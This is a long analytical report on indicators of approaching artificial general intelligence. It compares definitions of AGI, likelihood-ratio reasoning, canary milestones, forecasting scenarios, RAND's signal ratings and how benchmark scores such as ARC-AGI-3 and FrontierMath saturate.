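# Indicators of approaching artificial general intelligence and how reliable they are

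## What AGI means here, and what makes a signal informative

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains, except where a source's own definition is given. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted as it has spread beyond the technical literature.

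In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

An indicator of approaching AGI is something observable whose value should differ depending on whether AGI is near or far. Examples include test scores, spending on computing power, the share of AI research that AI systems do, and expert forecasts. How strongly any of these supports a conclusion about AGI depends first on which definition of AGI the conclusion uses.

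### Four definitions

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt the economic definition above as their working definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. It resembles the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but sets a lower bar because systems need only match people and need not be autonomous. Sarma and colleagues concede that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is.

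The largest surveys of AI researchers use stricter targets. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about two of them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey for the research group AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. These targets cover every task or occupation, not just most, and a machine that equals a worker at twice the cost meets neither. The first wording goes back at least to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

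Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, whose prose was mostly drafted by language models under human review, nevertheless describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question's wording rules out. Some respondents may have misread the question the same way. An occupation consists of tasks, so the forecast dates for the two targets should be close together, yet the surveyed researchers put them about 70 years apart.

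Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replace the single threshold with a grid. One side of it is performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
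| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The other dimension is generality, which classes a system as narrow or general. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most non-physical tasks, so superb coding doesn't raise the level of a system that is mediocre at the rest. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most existing definitions of AGI, while "Exceptional AGI" better fits the one in OpenAI's charter. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement of a system but disagree on whether it is AGI, because their thresholds are two levels apart. Autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, has a separate scale, and Morris and colleagues tie it to how people choose to deploy the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade generality in five degrees by the breadth of tasks a system has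 mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object to treating generality as a yes-or-no property.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities in people. Their AGI matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results, and give each a weight of 10%:

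- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both scores predate the models of 2026. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. A system that was perfect in everything else would score 90% and still have what Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. They also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems of 2025 do not pass under this family of definitions, because passing requires parity across the full profile.

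Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten faculties, with slight differences, and would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare it only with people who have the relevant skill. The difference matters because a system that translates Finnish could outperform nearly everyone in a representative sample, most of whom know no Finnish, and still be worse than the median translator.

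### One observation, several meanings

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the weight of evidence depends on the definition of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments where it has to discover the goal and the rules without instructions. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize tested the model independently and measured 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test) and 99.9% with a different one.

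For the psychometric definition, this is direct evidence about on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up a tenth of the total score, but it doesn't change the score of zero for memory storage. For RAND's definition, the evidence is indirect, because researchers still have to show that skill in these environments carries over to paid work. For full automation of labour, which includes the work of surgeons and truck drivers, it is close to no evidence.

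Profit, by contrast, is a better signal under economic definitions of AGI than under cognitive ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some definitions are based on economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reported understanding between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI is an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. A profit statement would settle whether a system met that definition. It would be very weak evidence that the system met a cognitive one because, as Hendrycks and colleagues remark, the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

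In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick offers a middle case, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that a person can do on a computer. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt. Mollick calls it "almost" AGI and acknowledges that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The keyboard result is decent evidence for AGI by his definition but much weaker evidence for AGI by RAND's.

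### Capability, deployment and transformation

Definitions also differ over when the clock stops. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- capability, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it
- deployment, when people have built that ability into widely used products and workflows
- transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable at scale

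A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right.

The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long this time. But quick sign-ups alone don't amount to transformation, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions.

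This report places AGI at the capability stage. Morris and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that legal, social and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use without changing what it can do. The choice also determines which indicators lead AGI and which lag it.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | When it moves, relative to AGI as a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power for training, investment | Often years before, since developers buy hardware before they train on it |
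| Capabilities | Test scores, length of tasks completed | Before arrival or at it |
| Use | Revenue, adoption, productivity, employment | Partly before, mostly after |
| Judgements | Expert surveys, forecasting platforms | At any time, usually in response to the other kinds |

A leading indicator changes early enough before AGI arrives for people to act on it. Whether an indicator is leading depends on what it is used to predict. A fall in hiring, for example, comes after the capability that causes it but before the wider transformation. The share of AI research that AI systems carry out belongs in two rows, because it is both a use of AI inside laboratories and a sign of what the systems can do. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains.

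Inputs such as computing power give the earliest signal of AGI but are the least closely tied to it. Some policy frameworks define AGI by an amount of computing power, which is comparatively easy to observe. Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude because the same input can produce different capabilities, developers can game a threshold, and the figures are often company secrets.

### The likelihood ratio

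An observation favours "AGI is near" only so far as it is more probable if AGI is near than if AGI is far. The likelihood ratio is the first of those probabilities divided by the second. Bayes' rule then gives the update, with belief written as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

"Near" needs a definite meaning, such as within five years. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

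The first example is another rise next year in the best score on a well-known benchmark. The probability of this is perhaps 0.95 if AGI is near and, say, 0.80 if AGI is far, because scores have been rising anyway. The ratio is about 1.19, so the new odds are about 0.30 and the observer's 20% becomes 23%. The headline may be dramatic, but the result should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems could autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. Suppose such an event has a probability of 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 1.5 and the probability that AGI is near rises from 20% to 60%. This event is less probable than the benchmark rise under either hypothesis, but it is stronger evidence because its probability depends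 more on which hypothesis is true.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. A signal that nearly everyone expects is poor evidence when it appears, but its absence is good evidence. If the benchmark score unexpectedly stops rising, the ratio is 0.05 to 0.20 and the probability falls from 20% to about 6%. If the rare event fails to occur, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.9 and the probability falls only to 10%.

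It is easy to overcount evidence when combining signals that overlap. Suppose the probability that AGI is near starts at 20%, and three observations each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If the observations are independent once it is fixed whether AGI is near or far, their ratios multiply to 8 and the probability rises to 67%. If all three carry the same information, the combined ratio is only 2 and the probability rises to 33%. Most real cases fall in between. The ratio for each later signal should be calculated with the earlier signals already known. If the second and third observations each add a factor of only 1.2, the probability rises to 42%.

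The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, for example, rates three signals as highly robust: growth in computing power, capital investment, and the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. But much of the investment buys the computing power, and some of the forecasts come from models that take computing power as their main input. An observer who multiplied the full likelihood ratios of all three would therefore count some of the same evidence more than once. The report also treats agreement among its "independent" forecasting methods as strengthening the signal, but warns elsewhere that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. The warning seems the better guide to how much weight that agreement deserves.

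### Three questions about reliability

"Reliable" can mean three things when people apply it to an indicator, and an indicator may do well on one and badly on another.

*Does the figure measure its quantity accurately?* Burnell and colleagues identify three sources of error: badly written prompts, a narrow choice of tasks, and randomness, which can give the same system very different results when it repeats a task. Scores also depend on the harness, the software used with the model. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% may both be accurate, because each describes the model together with a different harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness, though they grant that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

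Measurement error makes a signal less informative. Suppose reports of the rare event above are wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the event happened. The ratio for a *report* of the event then drops from 6 to about 3.2, and the observer should end at a probability of 45% instead of 60%.

*Does the quantity track general ability?* Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. This is harder to judge for AI systems because their abilities are uneven in ways that human abilities are not. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how performance on one task carries over to another are therefore badly off. Strengths can also hide gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers give a model enormous amounts of text at once to make up for its inability to store new memories, which works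 for a while but fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

A signal that is measured accurately may still be a poor predictor of AGI. RAND rates computing power "high" for its consistency and independence as a signal, and Sarma and colleagues state that this rating does not measure predictive accuracy. Computing power is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it.

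*Does the warning come early enough?* Employment statistics can accurately reflect machines replacing people and still arrive after the capability does. How early a warning must come depends on what somebody has to do with it. Sarma and colleagues want governments to examine dangerous capabilities before a system's release, so a signal that appears at release is too late for that purpose. Retraining schemes can wait until job losses show up in the data, but the legislation and administrative capacity behind them take years to put in place.

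## How signals are chosen, and why experts choose different ones

Most lists of AGI indicators start from things people already measure, such as benchmark scores or spending on chips. These measurements are convenient, but their availability is no reason to think they matter more than others. A few research teams have instead worked backwards from AGI, or from another outcome they cared about, and asked what would have to happen first.

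### Canaries

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone define a "canary" as a milestone that underpins many other milestones on the way to some larger event. The name comes from the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. To find canaries, experts list the milestones, draw arrows from each one to those it makes more likely, and pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows.

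The researchers applied their method to high-level machine intelligence, which they define as performance at the level of an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. The AI Impacts survey sets a much higher bar for the same term. They interviewed 25 people: nine in machine learning, five in other AI-related computer science, three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuroinformatics and engineering. The interviewers asked what deep learning would never be able to do and where its biggest limitations lay. They did not ask for dates, since few researchers have any training in forecasting. The researchers then turned the limitations into 34 milestones, from object permanence to causal reasoning.

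Two of these had the most outgoing arrows:

- *symbol-like representations*, which let a system attach a symbol to something it has learned and reuse it elsewhere (variable-binding)
- *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in new situations and revise it

Flexible memory illustrates how the map works. A system that learns continuously has to store old information, find it again and change it when new data comes in. A system whose rewards arrive late has to remember what it did. Drawing analogies means comparing something new with something stored. An advance in memory should therefore bring advances in all three abilities.

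A follow-up paper, *Artificial Canaries* (2021, reprinted as a book chapter in 2024), also counts bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is a milestone that blocks the only route to something important. The paper adds a third candidate, *positing unobservables*, which means using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The map's weak point is its arrows, which Cremer and Whittlestone drew without the panel of experts their method calls for. They describe the map as one of many possible ones. They also set no threshold for passing any canary, so comparing the canaries with the systems of 2026 takes some guesswork.

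Symbol-like representations were supposed to make grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory possible. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the psychometric test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but zero for storing long-term memories. Models may have acquired the representations and gained less from them than expected from the map, or they may have learned mathematics without them. Either way, an observer would have learned little from this canary about how much was still missing.

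Flexible memory has held up better, because it does seem to be what was missing, but GPT-6 Astra's results complicate that judgment. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the harness with which the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Software around the model can apparently serve some of the functions of memory within a task, but that doesn't show that the model could learn a job over several weeks. The model's 62.7% score on the standard harness also fits poorly with the map, in which success in irregular environments without clear rewards depends on flexible memory.

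ARC-AGI-3 also comes closest to testing whether a system can posit unobservables, because a player has to infer an unstated goal and rules. Astra's score suggests substantial progress on this ability, though hidden rules in a game are a narrow sample of what Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind. On this reading, one of the three canaries is still informative in 2026.

### The differences between two scenarios

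In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Steve Newman wrote the slowest and the fastest scenarios he could defend and used the differences between them as indicators. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

In the slow scenario, models keep improving at self-contained problems with clear right answers but struggle with everything else, and by 2035 AI matters about as much as the smartphone. In the fast scenario, machine-generated training data replaces scarce human text, AI tools speed up the laboratories' work, and several breakthroughs arrive in quick succession. Newman still had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028.

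If the world was on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The verdicts below are rough assessments as of early October 2026.

| Newman's indicator | Score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, and not only in mathematics and coding | Met for mathematics, uncertain elsewhere |
| AI handles tasks that need context from outside a chat window | Partly met |
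| Systems make fewer silly mistakes and resist trickery | No clear verdict |
| Organisations widely adopt agents, which pursue goals with little supervision | Partly met |
| AI completes tasks lasting several hours | Met in tests |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Partly met |
| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Hard for outsiders to judge |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Met |
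| At least one fundamental breakthrough arrives each year | Not clearly met |

Newman thought 2025 might bring superhuman scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge. The mathematics result came later. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath by September 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score that Sarma and colleagues report is 37%, for Gemini 3 Pro.

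The length of tasks that AI models can complete increased sooner. METR estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time, and in 2026 it put the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' capital spending was on course to rise from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026.

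Evidence about everyday use is thinner. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In Mollick's keyboard games, a model navigated unfamiliar software on its own, but this is a single anecdote. The breakthroughs Newman particularly wanted were continuous learning and better access to information outside the model. The context-management features in Astra's harness may be a step towards the second, but they hardly amount to a breakthrough on the scale he described.

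Counting the "met" rows would be misleading, because Newman's slow scenario also includes ever more impressive results on FrontierMath. Those results were likely in both scenarios, so they do little to show which one is happening. Task length is better evidence. In the slow scenario, problems that take people more than a few hours prove especially hard for AI, and that has not happened, at least on METR's tasks. The pullback in investment that Newman thought the slow scenario might bring has not happened either. These two points count against the slow scenario, but nobody has good measures of several developments that would confirm the fast one.

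Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he left it off his public list because he doubted outsiders could see it.

### Ranking questions by how much they would change a forecast

Newman chose indicators by judgement, as did Cremer and Whittlestone. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to put numbers on the choice. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and related fields and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee gave a probability for an "ultimate question", whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then named earlier events that would shift that probability. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive.

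The institute turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or did not happen. A question's *value of information* is how much a forecaster expects learning the answer to change their belief.

One of the highest-scoring questions is whether AI systems will strip many people of basic rights or access by 2030. Any of several events would make the answer yes, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets affecting at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

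McCaslin and colleagues note that there are several ways to express value of information mathematically. A simple version squares each possible change in belief, weights it by its probability, and compares the total with what a perfect answer would give. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance and would put extinction at 11% if it happened and 1% if it didn't. Her current estimate must then be 2%:

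0.10 × 11% + 0.90 × 1% = 2%

A yes would move her up by 9 percentage points and a no would move her down by 1. The weighted total is:

0.10 × 9² + 0.90 × 1² = 9

A perfect oracle would move her from 2% to either 100% or 0%:

0.02 × 98² + 0.98 × 2² = 196

The question therefore resolves 9/196 of her uncertainty, or about 4.6%. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening would resolve about 0.1%. Questions score high on this measure when they are both important and open.

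The question about rights scored an average of 3.55% among the real superforecasters, on the institute's own version of the measure. A question about large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response scored highest, at 6.34%. For comparison, the institute also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms. The highest score among those was 0.28%, and a question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the existing ones.

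These rankings don't apply to AGI. A superforecaster who thinks human-level AI is quite likely and quite safe, for example, would hardly change her forecast of extinction when it arrived. But the same calculation can be used for signs of AGI. With the invented probabilities from the previous section, it gives about 2.6% for another rise in a well-known benchmark and 25% for a system that completes software projects lasting several weeks.

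The scores are limited because they record how far people *expect* to change their minds, and some of the forecasts took under a minute. The experts and superforecasters in the study preferred different questions, with the experts giving more weight to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether that reflects expertise or worry, because most of their experts were highly concerned about AI and their superforecasters were sceptics. The first real check will come when questions resolve in 2030. Ten questions opened to public forecasting in August 2024 as Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

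### RAND's two lists

Sarma and colleagues began with signals that already feature in strategic discussions and rated how robust each one is.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts shifting towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the pools of forecasters are biased |
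| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Assumes that current methods and benchmarks continue |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions shift the date |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into training it.

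The ratings cover consistency and independence, not predictive accuracy. Computing power has a high rating, but it could grow steadily for a decade whether or not AGI was close, in which case its likelihood ratio would be near 1.

The other list covers what analysts should monitor and leaves out forecasts. Most of its five domains relate to a question on which experts disagree.

| Domain | What to monitor | What it would help to settle |
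|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning tests that memorisation can't solve | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does, and its part in new ideas | Whether AI-assisted research could compress timelines |
| Economic utility | Productivity across skill levels, depth of adoption, national statistics | How large the gap is between capability and economic change |
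| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | Whether returns diminish at extreme scale |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operations | Whether knowledge has turned into practical ability |

This list is the more useful of the two for judging how close AGI is, because it links a signal to a hypothesis. However, the status Sarma and colleagues give for each domain has quickly become outdated. In early 2026 they described frontier models as well below expert level on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Elsewhere in the same report, Gemini 3 Deep Think scores about 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

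Sarma and colleagues also advise against using the domains as trip wires that set off an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning once a system has crossed them.

Two researchers can agree that a test score is accurate but disagree about how strongly it suggests that AGI is near, because they have different views of what AGI requires.

### Are current methods sufficient?

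Some researchers expect larger training runs and modest improvements to today's methods to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues call them scaling maximalists. They place Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in this group and treat *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as the most detailed public statement of the view.

Some experts rely on trends. Scaling laws have held across several orders of magnitude, and these experts see no principled reason for the pattern to break at any particular size. They discount the mistakes of current models because more scale or better tools may remove them.

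Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that the current trend will not lead to general intelligence because large language models lack sensory grounding, a model of how the world works and the ability to plan. He proposes systems that would learn abstract representations by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text. For anyone who accepts this argument, high scores on written tests are weak evidence, because a system could earn them without the missing abilities. A machine that planned well in surroundings it had never encountered would be much stronger evidence.

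Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, is more sceptical and doubts how far deep learning as a whole can go. Sceptical researchers pay most attention to brittleness, meaning failures on problems that differ slightly from the training data, and to weak causal understanding. They give little weight to fluent answers. They also watch the supply of text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032, and it is not yet clear how far synthetic data can replace it.

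Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. If models from these runs reliably handled unfamiliar reasoning, causal inference and long multi-step problems, that would be strong evidence against the views of LeCun and Marcus, while continued brittleness would be evidence against those of Amodei and the AI Futures Project. Both sides expect higher scores on familiar benchmarks, so those scores wouldn't help decide between them.

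Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is the right kind of evidence because the environments are unfamiliar, but it did not end the argument. In September 2026, LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. One reason the argument continues is that nobody defined in advance what would count as a new method. Newman classes training models to reason at length as a major breakthrough, but a scaling maximalist can call it an incremental improvement, so each side can claim the results as support.

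### Does research automation compound?

Amodei describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research help produce the next generation, which is better at both. *AI 2027* follows such a loop from present capabilities to automated AI research. For people who expect this, useful signals are the share of research that AI does and the length of the tasks it can complete. They have reason to discount national economic statistics, because years of progress could happen inside a few laboratories before much of it reached the economy.

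Other researchers expect bottlenecks. Experiments need computing power, good ideas may become harder to find, and some work may resist automation. Newman uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why this could matter so much. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of at most:

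1 / (1 − *p*)

Automating half the work can at most double its speed, automating 90% can make it at most 10 times as fast, and automating 99% at most 100 times. In Newman's slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the people searching for breakthroughs.

The formula makes the share of automated research a misleading indicator. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speed, as does going from zero to 50%. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their longer timelines if AI largely automates more than 50% of AI research. On this simple model, where the share means working time, passing 50% would at most double the speed of research. It would matter mainly as a sign that higher percentages might follow.

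Automation can also rise without accelerating progress, because laboratories may need the extra labour just to maintain their current pace if each advance takes more effort than the one before. A large and rising share of automated research with no change in the speed of progress would therefore count against the AI Futures Project's view. People who expect bottlenecks would have to reconsider if capability gains accelerated as automation spread, especially without a matching increase in computing power.

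Outsiders can't easily check either result. The best data are internal productivity figures and records of code changes, but these belong to companies with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Researchers' impressions aren't a reliable substitute. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Some sceptics about current methods suspect that today's systems can't invent the new architectures that AGI would need. If so, AI could take over nearly all routine engineering without bringing AGI much closer, and a high share of automated engineering work would be a false alarm.

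### How fast does diffusion follow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, and somebody has to accept liability when things go wrong. People who hold this view trust evidence of deep integration into work and of measured productivity. They discount test scores and sign-ups, which can be quick and shallow. Newman quotes Narayanan as saying that the hard problems for AI "don't tend to be measured by benchmarks".

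Those who expect rapid diffusion reply that sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and help remove the obstacles to its own use. They add that competition could push companies and governments to adopt it. So they discount the history of older technologies and today's productivity figures, since neither involves a system of that kind.

The economic evidence does little to show which camp is right. A study of Danish workers that Sarma and colleagues cite found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024. Slow diffusion would produce that result, but so would the early phase of a *productivity J-curve*, in which companies spend years on training and reorganisation before the gains show up in statistics. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this disagreement can be resolved step by step, and suspect that settling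 it may take much more capable systems.

Deep, rapid adoption of AI in heavily regulated work such as medicine or law would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The opposing view would be hard to defend if systems that could plainly do most of a job went unused for years, with no sign that their abilities were helping to overcome the obstacles to adoption.

Neither outcome would be strong evidence of how near AGI is as a capability. Slow adoption is evidence against AGI being near only to the extent that the systems' own limitations cause it. Newman says that if regulation or entrenched interests hold back AI, that doesn't show that progress towards AGI is slow. He considers inertia more ambiguous, because a truly flexible system should fit into an organisation about as easily as a new employee does.

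## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

How much a benchmark score is worth as evidence about AGI depends on how the benchmark turns a model's behaviour into a number.

### From tasks to a score

A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a harness through which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the results. Often the rule is just the percentage of correct answers. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, has a more demanding one. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it compares the number of actions a person needed on each level with the number the AI needed:

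level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score for a level is the square of the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the AI needs. It can't exceed 100%, and later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 100 gets 1%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 12 gets 69%. Squaring penalises brute-force search, but it also means that a model can finish a level and still score close to zero.

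Sources define the human baseline in the formula differently. At the launch in March 2026, The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead uses the median player among those who completed the level, which is easier to match. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games, even though people solved every environment in the benchmark.

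As models improve, their scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve. At first nearly all the tasks are too hard, then models become able to do many of them at about the same time, and finally only a few very hard or faulty ones remain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing gets 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but two years later GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is around 93%. Models kept improving after 2023, but the test had become saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

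Scoring rules that give no credit for partial success make the middle of the curve steeper. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it completes each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

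If a model must get ten independent steps right to complete a task, raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate from about 35% to about 90%. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes does better than this calculation predicts. Because the improvement in accuracy might take several rounds of steady progress, a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability. A low score is not much reassurance either, because a model that succeeds on 11% of these tasks may already get 80% of the steps right.

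### The lifetimes of hard tests

Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder tests, and these have not lasted long either.

| Test | Tasks | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 24% (winning competition entry, 2025) | 91% (winning competition entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.37% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026, with a harness suited to the model) |
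| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions across many subjects | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-2 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and describe specialised entries that run offline. General-purpose models had reached similar scores earlier, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 90.4% in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and was the first model to do so according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The Humanity's Last Exam figures come from Lee. QbitAI reported the 5% on FrontierMath, and the 98% is OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra. The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, corrected the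 problem set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, no longer worked as a measure of coding ability because the test had defects.

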